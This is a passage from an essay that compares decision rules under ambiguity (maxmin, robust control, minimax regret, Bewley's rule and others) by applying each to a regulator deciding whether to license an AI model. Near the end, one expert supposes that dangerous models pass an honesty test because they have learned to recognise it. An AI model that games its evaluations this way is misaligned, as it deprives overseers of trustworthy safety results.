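Permitting the model yields −950 at worst and 1,000 more than that if there is no disaster, so its value is −950 + 0.92 × 1,000 = −30. Restricting it is worth −375 + 0.92 × 400 = −7. The insurance policy alone is worth −45 + 0.001 × 1,000 = −44. In each case the missing weight goes to that option's worst outcome, and the values are the same as under maxmin.

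Schmeidler also relaxes the independence axiom, but differently. Two options are comonotonic if no state has a better outcome than another state under one option and a worse outcome under the other. Permitting and restricting are comonotonic, since both do better without a disaster. Buying insurance does better with a disaster, so it is not comonotonic with permitting, and one can hedge the other. Schmeidler requires independence only when all the options involved are comonotonic, so that none can hedge another in this way.

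The two rules agree whenever the weights are convex. For any events A and B, this means that:

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

The matching set for maxmin, called the core, then contains every probability that gives each event at least its weight. For the regulator, this means at least 0.92 for "no disaster" and at least 0.001 for "disaster", so p lies between 0.1 and 8 per cent.

The rules can also differ. Choquet weights may add up to more than one, in which case the person seeks ambiguity, something maxmin does not allow. Maxmin, in turn, can use some sets of probabilities that Choquet weights cannot fully describe. Suppose a regulator distinguishes small disasters from large ones, and knows only that a small one is at least twice as likely as a large one. The largest possible probability of a large disaster is then one third. Weights set to each event's minimum probability preserve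 that limit but lose the link between the two kinds of disaster. They therefore allow a one-third chance of a large disaster with no chance of a small one, which the regulator knows to be wrong.

Choquet expected utility also requires a weight for every combination of outcomes, since the weight of "red or black" no longer follows from the weights of red and black. With two outcomes there are two weights to choose, but with ten there are 1,022. A regulator with a long list of possible AI harms would probably find it easier to state a range for the few probabilities that matter most.

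### Robust control

Policymakers often have a best estimate that they don't fully trust. To deal with this, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control theory, which engineers had developed for systems they could describe only roughly. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) analyses economies in which both private agents and policymakers recognise that their models are approximations.

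Suppose that the regulator's reference estimate is q = 0.0405, the average of the two experts. The regulator also considers other probabilities, but charges a price for each according to how far it is from the reference. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy:

R = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The value of an option is then:

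V = the minimum, over all p, of [expected value at p + θR]

The parameter θ is the penalty, in billions of dollars, for each unit of relative entropy. A high θ means that the regulator trusts the reference estimate, because moving p away from it incurs a large penalty. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on these methods, describes the calculation as a game against a malevolent second agent. This imaginary opponent chooses p to make the total as low as possible, but moving p away from the reference estimate adds the penalty to the total.

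With θ = 500, the opponent raises the probability of disaster under "permit" from 4.05 to about 23.8 per cent. The expected value falls to about −188, and adding the penalty of 123 makes the option worth about −65. Under "restrict" the stakes are smaller, so the penalty stops the opponent from raising the probability above 8.6 per cent. The expected value is then about −9.3, and adding the penalty of 10.1 makes the option worth about 0.8. Delay is still worth 0, so the regulator restricts the model.

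A probability of 23.8 per cent is almost three times what the worried expert believes. The opponent can go beyond the experts' range because only θ limits it. The regulator would have to raise θ to about 1,400 to bring the figure for "permit" down to about 8 per cent. The two options would then be worth about −8 and 6, and the regulator would still restrict. The regulator restricts for any θ from about 465 to about 24,000, delays below that range, and permits above it.

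Instead of penalising probabilities for their distance from the reference, the regulator could allow any probability within a fixed distance of it. The problem then becomes maxmin over a set built around the best estimate. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, work out how several such formulations relate to one another and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. The choice of formulation can change the regulator's decision. If relative entropy is limited to about 0.0158, the set runs from roughly 1.1 to 8 per cent, and the regulator delays because 8 per cent now carries no more penalty than the reference of 4.05 per cent.

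Hansen and Miao (2018) point out in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments* that decision problems with an entropy penalty are special cases of a broader family called variational preferences. These keep uncertainty aversion but weaken certainty-independence, so the size of the stakes can affect the ranking. If every amount in the licensing example were 100 times smaller and θ stayed at 500, the regulator would permit the model, because the potential losses would be too small for the opponent to move the probability far. A maxmin regulator would delay at either scale.

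Choosing θ is hard. Economists can infer it from asset prices, as the QuantEcon lecture explains, but a regulator would struggle to find a comparable price for AI disasters. θ can also be interpreted in more than one way. In QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, the same decision rules follow from mathematically equivalent preferences that involve a special kind of risk aversion and no distrust of the estimate. The regulator who restricts the model might therefore be sure that the chance of disaster is 4.05 per cent and strongly dislike risk. Robust control handles doubt about a best estimate well, but it accounts for disagreement between experts only if someone chooses θ with that disagreement in mind. If both experts had said 4.05 per cent, the calculation would be the same unless the regulator also changed θ.

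### Who fixes the set

Suppose that the worried expert reconsiders and lowers the estimate from 8 to 5 per cent. The worst expected values become 0 for permitting, 5 for restricting and 0 for delay. The maxmin regulator, who was going to delay, now restricts the model. At 4 per cent the regulator would permit it, because permitting would be worth at least 10 and restricting at least 9. The other rules respond differently:

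| Rule | Higher estimate 8% | Higher estimate 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility, equal trust | Permit | Permit |
| Maxmin | Delay | Restrict |
| Best and worst cases, α = 0.8 | Delay | Permit |
| Robust control, θ = 500, average as reference | Restrict | Restrict |

Choquet expected utility gives the same answers as maxmin if the regulator sets the weights as before. The regulator with α = 0.8 switches from delaying the model to permitting it without restrictions, although neither the benefits nor the possible damage has changed.

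The theorems do not determine whether the upper limit should be 8 or 5 per cent. They start with a person's choices and derive a set of probabilities that would explain them. Ghirardato and colleagues stress that this set has "no objective meaning", so two people with the same information may have different sets. That is acceptable in a theory of individual behaviour, but a public regulator would have to defend its set to companies that want a licence and to people who might be harmed.

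Under maxmin, whoever picks the experts may decide the outcome. With answers as spread out as those in the Delphi study, adding or removing a few participants could easily move the top of the range by three percentage points. A company would gain from excluding the most worried expert, and an opponent of the model would gain from adding someone even more worried. An agency could protect itself by ignoring, say, the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers. This seems sensible, but it brings back a judgement about how much each estimate should count, which maxmin was supposed to avoid.

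The agency must also decide when to change its set of plausible probabilities. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) trained automated investment and hedging policies in simulated markets. When a hidden feature of the market stayed fixed during training, the policies gradually learned to infer it and stopped guarding against other possibilities, so they did badly if it later changed. Policies trained in markets where the hidden feature kept shifting stayed robust, and in a large hedging test they did better on real market data. A regulator could make the same mistake as the first group of policies if it lowered its upper estimate after several years of safe releases and the next AI model differed from the earlier ones in ways that matter.

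The choice of set would matter even to a regulator who rejected maxmin. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows how the same set can support both maxmin and a stricter test, in which one option beats another only if it does better under every probability in the set.

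## Models that weigh estimates, limit regret or require unanimity

Someone who finds the maxmin rule too cautious but still thinks expert disagreement should affect the decision can choose from several other rules.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

One approach is to weigh the estimates and then penalise options whose value depends heavily on which estimate is right. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule of this kind. The regulator works out an option's expected utility under each estimate, transforms each result with a function φ, and averages them:

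V(f) = μ(p₁) φ(E₁[u(f)]) + μ(p₂) φ(E₂[u(f)]) + …

Here E₁[u(f)] is the expected utility of option f if the first estimate is right, and μ(p₁) is how much the regulator trusts that estimate. These weights add up to 1. If φ is a straight line, the regulator makes the same choices as under subjective expected utility. If φ rises ever more slowly, a shortfall in expected utility under one estimate counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the regulator is ambiguity-averse.

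A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a higher a means more aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues derive this form as the case of constant ambiguity aversion, in which adding the same sure amount to every option leaves the ranking unchanged. It also lets us express the result in billions of dollars, as the certain amount that the regulator would consider just as good as the option. With equal trust in the two experts, this "certainty equivalent" for permitting the model is:

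−(1/a) × ln[½ exp(−49a) + ½ exp(30a)]

For a = 0.01, the two exponentials are about 0.61 and 1.35. Their average is 0.98, which gives a certainty equivalent of 1.9.

| Option | Average of the two estimates | a = 0.01 | a = 0.1 | Worst estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit | 9.5 | 1.9 | −23 | −30 |
| Restrict | 8.8 | 7.6 | −0.5 | −7 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator permits the model if a is below about 0.001, restricts it if a is between about 0.001 and 0.09, and delays it if a is higher. As a rises, the values approach those in the last column, so maxmin is the case of unlimited ambiguity aversion.

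Unlike maxmin, the rule depends on how many experts hold each view. If 99 of 100 equally trusted experts say 0.1 per cent and one says 8 per cent, the regulator with a = 0.01 permits the model. With a = 0.1, permitting is worth about 15.7 and restricting about 22.6, so even this very cautious regulator allows a restricted release.

With this φ, the calculation is also equivalent to a version of robust control in which the imaginary opponent changes the weight the regulator gives each expert. For a = 0.01, the opponent raises the worried expert's weight under "permit" from 50 to about 69 per cent. The implied chance of disaster is then 5.5 per cent, and it can never exceed 8 per cent. In the earlier robust control example, the opponent raised it to 23.8 per cent.

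Klibanoff and colleagues see the smooth model's main advantage as separating beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity, which maxmin combines in a single set of probabilities. Here, μ describes what the regulator believes about the experts and φ describes how much the regulator dislikes ambiguity. A public body could in principle ask scientists for μ and politicians for φ.

But a regulator who can put exactly 50 per cent on each expert could multiply the probabilities and get 4.05 per cent. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, notes that the smooth model can violate the principle that a 20 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance of a prize is the same as a 10 per cent chance of it. This looks like a failure to multiply. In reply, Klibanoff and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a person may want to be more careful with a guess that some expert has a 20 per cent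 chance of being the best informed than with a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, because the guess is less reliable.

Hill thinks this reply undermines the separation of beliefs from attitudes. The experts should judge how solid a guess is, yet the model accounts for it in φ, which was supposed to contain only the policymaker's attitude. The model gives the same answer whether a panel has good reasons for equal weights or says "50–50" because someone demanded a number. This is a serious problem for AI risks, where equal weights often just mean that nobody knows whom to trust.

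The original axioms also involve bets on which estimate is right, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle such a bet about AI disasters. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) instead derives the model from choices between ordinary options. It concentrates on people who believe that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities, a belief that is more plausible for frequent events than for catastrophes.

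### Minimax regret

A regulator who doesn't want to weight the estimates could instead try to avoid large mistakes. Savage proposed a rule for this in 1951, now called minimax regret. An option's regret under a given estimate is how far it would fall short of the best available option if that estimate were right. The regulator chooses the option whose largest regret across the estimates is smallest.

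If the optimistic expert is right, the best choice is to permit, which is worth 49. If the worried expert is right, the best choice is to delay, which is worth 0. Subtracting each option's expected value from these gives:

| Option | Regret if 0.1% is right | Regret if 8% is right | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict | 24.4 | 7 | 24.4 |
| Delay | 49 | 0 | 49 |

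The regulator restricts the model, which isn't the best choice under either estimate but is never more than 24.4 billion worse than the best. The economist Charles Manski has long recommended this rule for public policy. Manski (2025) argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that a decision with a small maximum regret is close to optimal whatever the truth turns out to be.

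Savage had a further reason for preferring regret to the worst-case approach, which he called "ultra-pessimistic". According to Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, he objected that the worst-case approach can lead people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they collect. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) identifies a general class of policy problems in which ignoring all the data is optimal by the worst-case standard. This is easiest to understand when the quality of the data is in doubt, because in the worst case the data are worthless. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) uses minimax regret to avoid this problem. Its decision-maker learns from data of unknown quality, but more slowly than someone who knows their quality, and with large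 samples always draws weaker conclusions than the data support.

Planners already use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) lists proposals to apply it to flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. It appeals to public bodies because it needs no probabilities and follows a clear procedure, which helps when a decision will favour some firms over others. It also gives little weight to scenarios that will be terrible whatever the planner does. A simulation much simpler than any real planning decision had two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret had an average cost of 0.329, about 4 per cent lower than the 0.343 from choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost.

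#### When a rejected option changes the choice

Suppose a new law sets a deadline, so the regulator must either permit or restrict the model now. If the worried expert is right, restricting is the best remaining option, at −7. Permitting falls short of that by 23, whereas it fell short of delay by 30. The largest regrets are now 23 for permitting and 24.4 for restricting, so the regulator permits the model.

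Losing the option to delay makes the regulator drop the restrictions, even though it was not going to delay. The rule favours permitting when either restricting or delaying is the only alternative. It rejects permitting only when all three options are available.

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Many theorists accept the principle that it should not, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maxmin satisfies this principle because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, adding or removing options does not change the ranking of the rest.

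Anderson and Zachary add the practical worry that firms can exploit the rule. Suppose the company in the licensing example also applies for a fast-track release with fewer safety tests, worth 60 if the optimistic expert is right and −100 if the worried one is. The regulator will not approve the fast-track release, because its largest regret is 100. But the best option under the optimistic estimate is now worth 60, so the largest regret of restricting rises to 35.4, while that of permitting stays at 30. The company therefore obtains an ordinary licence without restrictions by submitting an application that it expects the regulator to reject.

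Defenders reply that the option to delay is relevant. If the worried expert is right, delay is the regulator's best option, so removing it changes how bad a mistake permitting the model would be. Anderson and Zachary describe a set of axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye that lead to minimax regret. Under one of them, if some existing option is at least as good as a new one in every scenario, adding the new one must not change the decision unless the decision-maker picks it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar axiom for choices that depend on data. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), this kind of axiom rules out the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look more attractive. Manski goes further in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) and denies that obeying Chernoff's principle is a virtue in itself.

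These replies may satisfy a person making a private choice. They do not solve the regulator's problem with the fast-track plan, because that plan is the best option if the optimistic expert is right and so cannot be dismissed as a decoy. An agency that used minimax regret would need to decide in advance which options to compare, and not let applicants add others.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) deals with options that expire by keeping them in the comparison. If people keep comparing their choices with opportunities they have already given up, and learn nothing new, their preferences do not reverse over time. A regulator that had once been able to delay would still compare permitting with delay after the deadline, and would still restrict. The regulator is then consistent, but it judges its choices against a delay that is no longer possible.

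#### Extreme estimates and partial releases

Kurtz and van Parys (2026) show in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that minimax regret can offer less protection against the worst case than simply trusting a forecast, because it also limits the regret from missing out on the best case. In the example without delay, a regulator who gave the worried expert 52 per cent of the weight and maximised expected utility would restrict the model. A regret-minimising regulator would permit it and accept an expected loss of 30 billion, instead of 7 billion, if the worried expert is right.

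The rule also depends on a few extreme estimates. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner can vary n quantities continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. The choice of scenarios can therefore determine the answer, just as the choice of experts can under maxmin.

If the regulator can treat customers differently, minimax regret often leads to a compromise. Manski (2025) considers a planner choosing between two treatments for people it cannot tell apart, without knowing which treatment is better. To minimise the largest regret, the planner gives some people one treatment and the rest the other. In the licensing example, the regulator would allow about 37 per cent of customers to use the full model and 63 per cent the restricted one. This would reduce the largest regret from 24.4 to 15.4.

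This calculation assumes that both the benefits and the expected harm are proportional to the number of customers. That may be reasonable for fraud or bad medical advice, but it would be wrong for a disaster that a single user could cause, because giving the full model to 37 per cent of customers might be almost as dangerous as giving it to everyone.

### Unanimity and the status quo

All the rules so far produce a decision even when the experts disagree about which option is better. The economist Truman Bewley thought that a person facing such disagreement may have no preference, and his *Knightian Decision Theory* drops the axiom that people can rank every pair of options. In his model, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative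 is better in this sense.

In the licensing example, no option passes this test against any other:

- Permitting is better than delaying if the optimistic expert is right (49 against 0) and worse if the worried one is (−30 against 0).
- Restricting is also better than delaying under the optimistic estimate (24.6 against 0) and worse under the other (−7 against 0).
- Permitting is better than restricting under the optimistic estimate (49 against 24.6) and worse under the other (−30 against −7).

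The regulator therefore leaves things as they are. Under the law, that keeps the model off the market if companies need a licence before releasing it, and on the market without restrictions if they may release it until a regulator intervenes. By choosing the default, the legislature has in effect already decided the case, much as a burden of proof can decide a trial.

The default also determines what evidence would change the outcome. When delay is the default, the regulator will allow a restricted release only if the worried expert's estimate falls from 8 to below 6.25 per cent. When permission is the default, it will impose restrictions only if the optimistic expert's estimate rises from 0.1 to above about 4.2 per cent. Two regulators with the same experts and values but different defaults could therefore keep opposite policies for years while new evidence came in.

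If the worried expert's estimate fell to 4.5 per cent, permitting and restricting would both be better than the status quo of delay under every estimate, but neither would be better than the other under all of them. The regulator would then have a reason to stop delaying but no guidance on whether to permit or restrict.

The rule is attractive because it avoids inventing a preference that the evidence does not support and, unlike maxmin, keeps the independence axiom. But its inertia assumption is hard to justify. A review of Bewley's published article, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), describes making the assumption precise and defending its rationality as the paper's central problem. A person may reasonably hesitate to give up something familiar when the alternative is unclear, but it is less obvious why a public body should give special weight to a default that may have arisen by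 accident or before anyone had thought of advanced AI.

### Confidence and stakes

People often rely on a rough estimate for a minor decision but want something better for a major one. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) builds a theory on this idea and illustrates it with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory near maize fields. Meteorologists disagree somewhat about whether its fumes would reach the crops, but the governor accepts a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that pollen will reach the other fields is the same, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times larger, so the governor now hesitates to rely on the same estimate.

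Hill gives the example of an urn of a million balls, each blue or red. A governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that there are at most ten. One bet pays $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. If there are 10,000 red balls, its expected value is −$100,000, so a governor who doesn't fully trust the advisers may refuse it. A second bet has the same odds, but all the amounts are a thousand times smaller. If the governor trusts the advisers enough for this bet, he values it at $9,989.90 and accepts it. Neither expected utility nor maxmin can explain refusing the first bet and accepting the second if the amounts are utilities, because multiplying all of them by a thousand does not change which option is better.

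To model this, Hill replaces the single set of probabilities with several sets, one inside another. The smallest contains only the most trusted estimates, and the larger ones add estimates that the decision-maker trusts less but does not rule out. A "cautiousness coefficient" determines which set to use for a given level of stakes. The decision-maker can then apply maxmin or another rule to that set.

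For the licensing example, suppose the regulator uses these invented levels:

| Worst possible loss from an option | Chances of disaster considered |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $10 billion | 4.05% |
| $10 billion to $500 billion | 2% to 6% |
| Over $500 billion | 0.1% to 8% |

In the version that Hill studies most closely, the stakes of an option are its worst possible outcome, and the decision-maker uses maxmin. Permitting the model could lose 950 billion, so the regulator uses the widest range and values permitting at −30. Restricting could lose 375 billion, so the regulator considers estimates no worse than 6 per cent and values restricting at 25 − 400 × 0.06 = 1. Delay is still worth 0, so the regulator restricts the model. A more cautious regulator might use the widest range for any option that could lose over 100 billion, and would then delay. If all the amounts were 100 times smaller, the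 original regulator would rely on 4.05 per cent alone and permit the model.

Hill (2018) argues that a model based on confidence in estimates separates facts from values better than the other models do. Experts rank estimates by how confident they are in them, without having to put numbers on that confidence. Policymakers then decide how much confidence a decision of a given importance requires. But AI experts who disagree about the probability of disaster may also disagree about which estimates deserve the most confidence.

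Tying caution to the stakes also gives companies an incentive to make each decision look small. A company could divide one large release into 100 smaller ones, each with a possible loss of under 10 billion, and the regulator would judge each by the 4.05 per cent estimate. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up the stakes of related releases.

The same idea can make Bewley's rule less dependent on the status quo. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that a person lacks a preference only when their confidence falls short of what the stakes require. If the regulator thought the range from 2 to 6 per cent was reliable enough for the licensing decision, restricting would be better than delay under every estimate in that range. A regulator that started from delay would then allow a restricted release. One that started from permission would still leave it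 in place, because permitting is better than restricting at 2 per cent and worse at 6 per cent.

### Comparing the models

Different decision rules can thus justify permitting, restricting or delaying the model, even with the same two estimates and the same values. Manski found similar variation in a study of public spending on infrastructure. Depending on the rule, a planner with partial knowledge could reasonably choose a wide range of spending levels, and so a large or a small government.

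The table applies each model to the full licensing example, with all three options available. Every model also needs utilities for the outcomes.

| Model | Other inputs | Choice | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective expected utility | One probability, here the average | Permit | Ignores how far the experts disagree |
| Maxmin | Set of probabilities | Delay | One extreme expert can decide the outcome |
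| Best and worst cases | Set of probabilities; weight α on the worst case | Permit if α is below 0.51, restrict up to 0.78, delay above | Ignores every estimate between the extremes |
| Choquet expected utility | A weight for every combination of outcomes | Delay, with each expert's lowest figures as weights | Needs too many weights when there are many outcomes |
| Robust control | Best estimate; penalty θ for departing from it | Restrict at θ = 500 | θ is hard to choose and need not reflect expert disagreement |
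| Smooth ambiguity | Trust in each estimate; aversion a | Restrict at a = 0.01, delay at a = 0.1 | Needs exact weights for experts whom nobody knows how to rank |
| Minimax regret | Set of probabilities; list of options | Restrict | Options that the regulator rejects can change the choice |
| Bewley's unanimity rule | Set of probabilities; status quo | Whatever the legal default is | An arbitrary default can decide the outcome |
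| Confidence-based maxmin | Nested sets of probabilities; caution required at each level of stakes | Restrict, with the levels above | Companies can split up decisions to lower the stakes |

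## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational, for a person and for a public body

The decision rules lead to different decisions about the licence, so the regulator needs a way to choose among them. It could start by asking which rules a rational person could follow. If ambiguity aversion is a mistake, the case for subjective expected utility is strongest. Economists and philosophers have argued since 1961 about whether ambiguity aversion is rational, and Berger and Bosetti describe the question as open.

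*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person who made it would not regret it after hearing an analysis that contains no new information. By this test, it is irrational to think an event less likely than one particular way it could happen, because people who make this error feel embarrassed when someone explains it. The test gives a less clear result for Ellsberg's choices, since some people stood by them after seeing the conflict with Savage's axioms. Critics have therefore looked for consequences that these people would find harder to accept.

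### Whether a number is better than none

Bayesians think that a rational person has a probability for everything uncertain, and that a few bets will always reveal it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the AI model causes a disaster, and the regulator must either buy or sell the ticket at a price someone else names. The regulator will buy if the price is low enough and sell if it is high enough. If the regulator is indifferent between buying and selling at $4.05, the Bayesian concludes that it puts the probability of disaster at 4.05 per cent.

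This method always produces a number, but the number may not explain the regulator's other choices. For a maxmin regulator that considers every probability from 0.1 to 8 per cent, buying the bet for x dollars is worth 0.10 − x, and selling it for x dollars is worth x − 8. The two are equal at $4.05. This regulator therefore gives the same answer as one that averages the experts' estimates, yet it delays the model that the other permits. If it were free to refuse both sides of the bet, it would buy only below 10 cents and sell only above $8.

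The Bayesian has a better argument in Savage's theorem, which shows that anyone who accepts its axioms must choose as if they had a single probability. The regulator has to decide anyway, so it may as well state its probability openly and keep its decisions consistent.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that assigning a probability without grounds is no more rational than admitting ignorance. They imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites", two words that mean nothing to the audience, and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. Treating true and false as equally likely gives one half. But cydophines could also include all abordites, partly overlap with them or be entirely separate, and giving all four possibilities equal chances gives one quarter. Both numbers are consistent with Savage's axioms,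 and so is complete certainty that smoking is harmless, which no evidence could then change.

They compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally. Someone who is equally cruel to everybody satisfies that principle, so morality must require something more. They argue that rational beliefs must likewise fit the evidence as well as one another. When the evidence is too thin to support a number, these two demands conflict, and a person may have to give up some consistency. They acknowledge that the alternatives have flaws too, since sticking to a default can be mere status quo bias and maxmin breaks the sure-thing principle. They conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

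I think this reply succeeds against an invented number, but it also counts against an invented range. The regulator's figure of 4.05 per cent depends on trusting two experts equally, which may have no better basis than the probability of one half given to cydophines. A maxmin regulator avoids that assumption but has to defend 8 per cent as the upper limit, when a slightly different panel might have said 5. The case for using a range is strongest when the evidence rules out probabilities outside it, as when an urn's owner has said that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

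### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa found a way to get known odds from an urn whose mix of red and black balls is unknown. You toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour comes out of the urn, there is an even chance that you bet on it. The unknown urn is then as good as one with 50 winning balls in 100, and better than one with 49. Anyone who still prefers the urn with 49 accepts a lower chance of winning and gets nothing in return.

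Tossing the coin helps only if you can commit to the result. Once it lands heads, you hold a bet on red with unknown odds, which is what you wanted to avoid. You might then want to toss it again, and again after that.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how people respond to Raiffa's argument. Students in California each made one bet for $10. They could bet on white from Box A, which held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, or on either green or yellow from Box B, which held 100 balls of those colours in an unknown proportion. In some sessions, a fourth option solved the problem of commitment by letting a coin toss after the draws determine whether they bet on green or yellow.

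Before betting, some students watched short videos. One explained that choosing the bet by coin toss wins half the time, whichever ball comes out of Box B. Another pointed out that once the coin has landed, nobody knows the odds of the resulting bet. Neither recommended a choice. In sessions without the coin option, the videos had students imagine tossing a coin.

| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option | Chose the coin |
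| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| For the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Against the coin | Not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

When the coin is available, betting on white is a mistake under both expected utility and the usual models of ambiguity aversion. Fewer students made this mistake after watching both videos, although the evidence for the drop is borderline (p = 0.057). Without the coin option, betting on white contradicts expected utility but not ambiguity aversion. The share of students who bet on white in this case rose from 45 to 58 per cent after both videos, but the rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.142).

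Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that, on reflection, more people find ambiguity aversion appealing than expected utility. Their clearest evidence is the gap between 58 and 23 per cent among students who saw both videos (p < 0.001), but they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The fact that 23 per cent turned down a strictly better bet also suggests that some apparent ambiguity aversion is just confusion, as do laboratory studies that link ambiguity aversion to errors with compound risk. But there is no sign that watching both sides of the argument made Ellsberg's choices rarer when there was no coin, as it should have if those choices were only a misunderstanding.

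Raiffa's coin would not help the regulator much in any case. It works because one bet wins whenever the other loses, but delaying the AI model is worth 0 whatever happens. Tossing a coin between permitting and delaying is worth 24.5 billion if the optimistic expert is right and −15 billion if the worried one is. The worst case is below 0, so a maxmin regulator would still delay.

### Changing one's mind after learning something

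The three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Consider a maxmin chooser who thinks that any number of the 60 could be black, and who then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If there are b black balls, the chance that the ball is red is now 30/(30 + b), and the chance that it is black is b/(30 + b). As b goes from 0 to 60, the chances of winning each bet cover these ranges:

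| Bet | Before learning anything | After learning the ball is not yellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red or yellow | 33% to 100% | 33% to 100% |
| Black or yellow | 67% | 0% to 67% |

At first the maxmin chooser prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because its worst-case chance of winning is 67 per cent rather than 33. After the news that the ball is not yellow, the worst-case chance is 0 for "black or yellow" and 33 per cent for "red or yellow", so the preference reverses. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won and the choice would not have mattered.

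Someone who doesn't foresee this can lose money for certain. Suppose they hold "red or yellow" and pay $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". If they then learn the ball isn't yellow, they pay another $1 to change back. Compared with never trading, they end up $1 worse off if the ball is yellow and $2 worse off if it isn't.

A person who does foresee the reversal has a different problem. Someone offers to tell them for free, before they choose a bet, whether the ball is yellow. If they listen, they will end up with "red or yellow", which they now value at $33, instead of "black or yellow", which they value at $67. They would therefore pay up to $33 not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose critique *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* appeared in 2009, think most economists would call this aversion to information absurd or irrational.

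A Bayesian, who assigns a single probability to each event, never has a reason to refuse free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a Bayesian's expected utility, as Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can free evidence be bad?*. A Bayesian can pick the best option for each possible result, which on average is at least as good as picking one option for all of them. Bradley and Steele use two urns of marbles to show how the proof fails for a maxmin chooser.

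A safety test could have the same effect. Suppose both experts now put the chance of disaster at 4 per cent and agree that half of all models like this one fail an honesty test. One thinks only the models that fail are dangerous, and the other thinks only those that pass are, because they have learned to recognise the test. At 4 per cent, permitting the model is worth 10 billion, restricting it 9 billion and delaying it 0, so without the test a maxmin regulator permits it. After either result, one expert puts the chance at 8 per cent and the other at 0. Permitting is then worth −30 billion at worst, restricting −7 billion and delaying 0, so the regulator delays. Since it would delay whatever the result, it would give up almost 10 billion to avoid a free test. A regulator that trusts the experts equally would still put the chance at 4 per cent after either result, so the test would be useless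 to it but do no harm.

#### Ways to avoid the reversal

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that people who refuse information need not dislike it. The person in the urn example would happily listen if they could commit in advance to betting on black. They avoid the news because it would lead them to a choice they now think is bad, much as someone quitting smoking throws away their cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected this comparison, arguing that a smoker can't reason away a craving but people can change how they think about uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that if the reversal survives careful reflection, it is part of what the person wants, and they needn't be ashamed of planning around it.

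This defence is more convincing for a private bettor than for a regulator. A regulator can bind itself, for example by announcing that it will permit the model whatever the honesty test shows. But if an expert then called the model twice as dangerous as before, the regulator would still have to permit it and explain why it had run the test.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict which sets of probabilities a person may use. If someone will first learn whether the ball is yellow, their set must include every combination of a plausible chance of "not yellow" and a plausible chance of red given "not yellow". This prevents reversals, and according to Siniscalchi it is the most popular approach in applications. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not exclude ordinary situations just because they cause problems for it, and they show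 that the urn is one of these. The chance of "not yellow" could be as low as one third, and so could the chance of red given "not yellow". Multiplying these gives one ninth, but the known chance of red is one third, so the natural set of probabilities for the urn violates the restriction. Someone could stay consistent by enlarging the set until it fits, but the lowest chance of "black or yellow" would then fall to 0, so they would prefer "red or yellow" from the start and no longer make Ellsberg's choices.

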